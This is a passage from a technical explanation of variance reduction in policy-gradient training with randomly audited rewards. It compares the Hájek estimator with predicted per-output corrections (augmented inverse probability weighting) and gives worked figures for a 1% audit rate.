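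The Hájek estimator can make the policy gradient estimate worse. It improves an estimate of the average reward because its numerator and denominator rise and fall together. In the gradient, each correction is multiplied by a score, and scores point in different directions and average to zero, so the numerator mostly stops moving with the denominator. The denominator still varies between batches, which adds noise. With about five audits per batch, dividing by the actual number of audits leaves the effective correction at −1.99 but increases the variance of the audit term by about 28%.

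Predicting the correction for each output helps more. The trainer adds the predicted correction to every output's reward right away and, if the output is audited, also adds the prediction's error divided by p. Because this amounts to using a better proxy, the reward stays unbiased for the same reason the audit-scaled reward does, even if the predictions are poor. Statisticians call the general method augmented inverse probability weighting, and Khan and Ugander also apply their mixture to it.

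With the warning flag from the running example, the predicted corrections are −0.8 for flagged outputs and −0.05 for the others. At a uniform audit rate of 1%, the variance from audits falls from 39.6 to 26.7. A flagged output that fails its audit receives about −121 instead of −200, but one that passes receives about +79, to make up for the −0.8 that all flagged outputs receive in advance. Half-size spikes in both directions still inflate a batch's standard deviation, so these rewards also need a scale computed without the audits.
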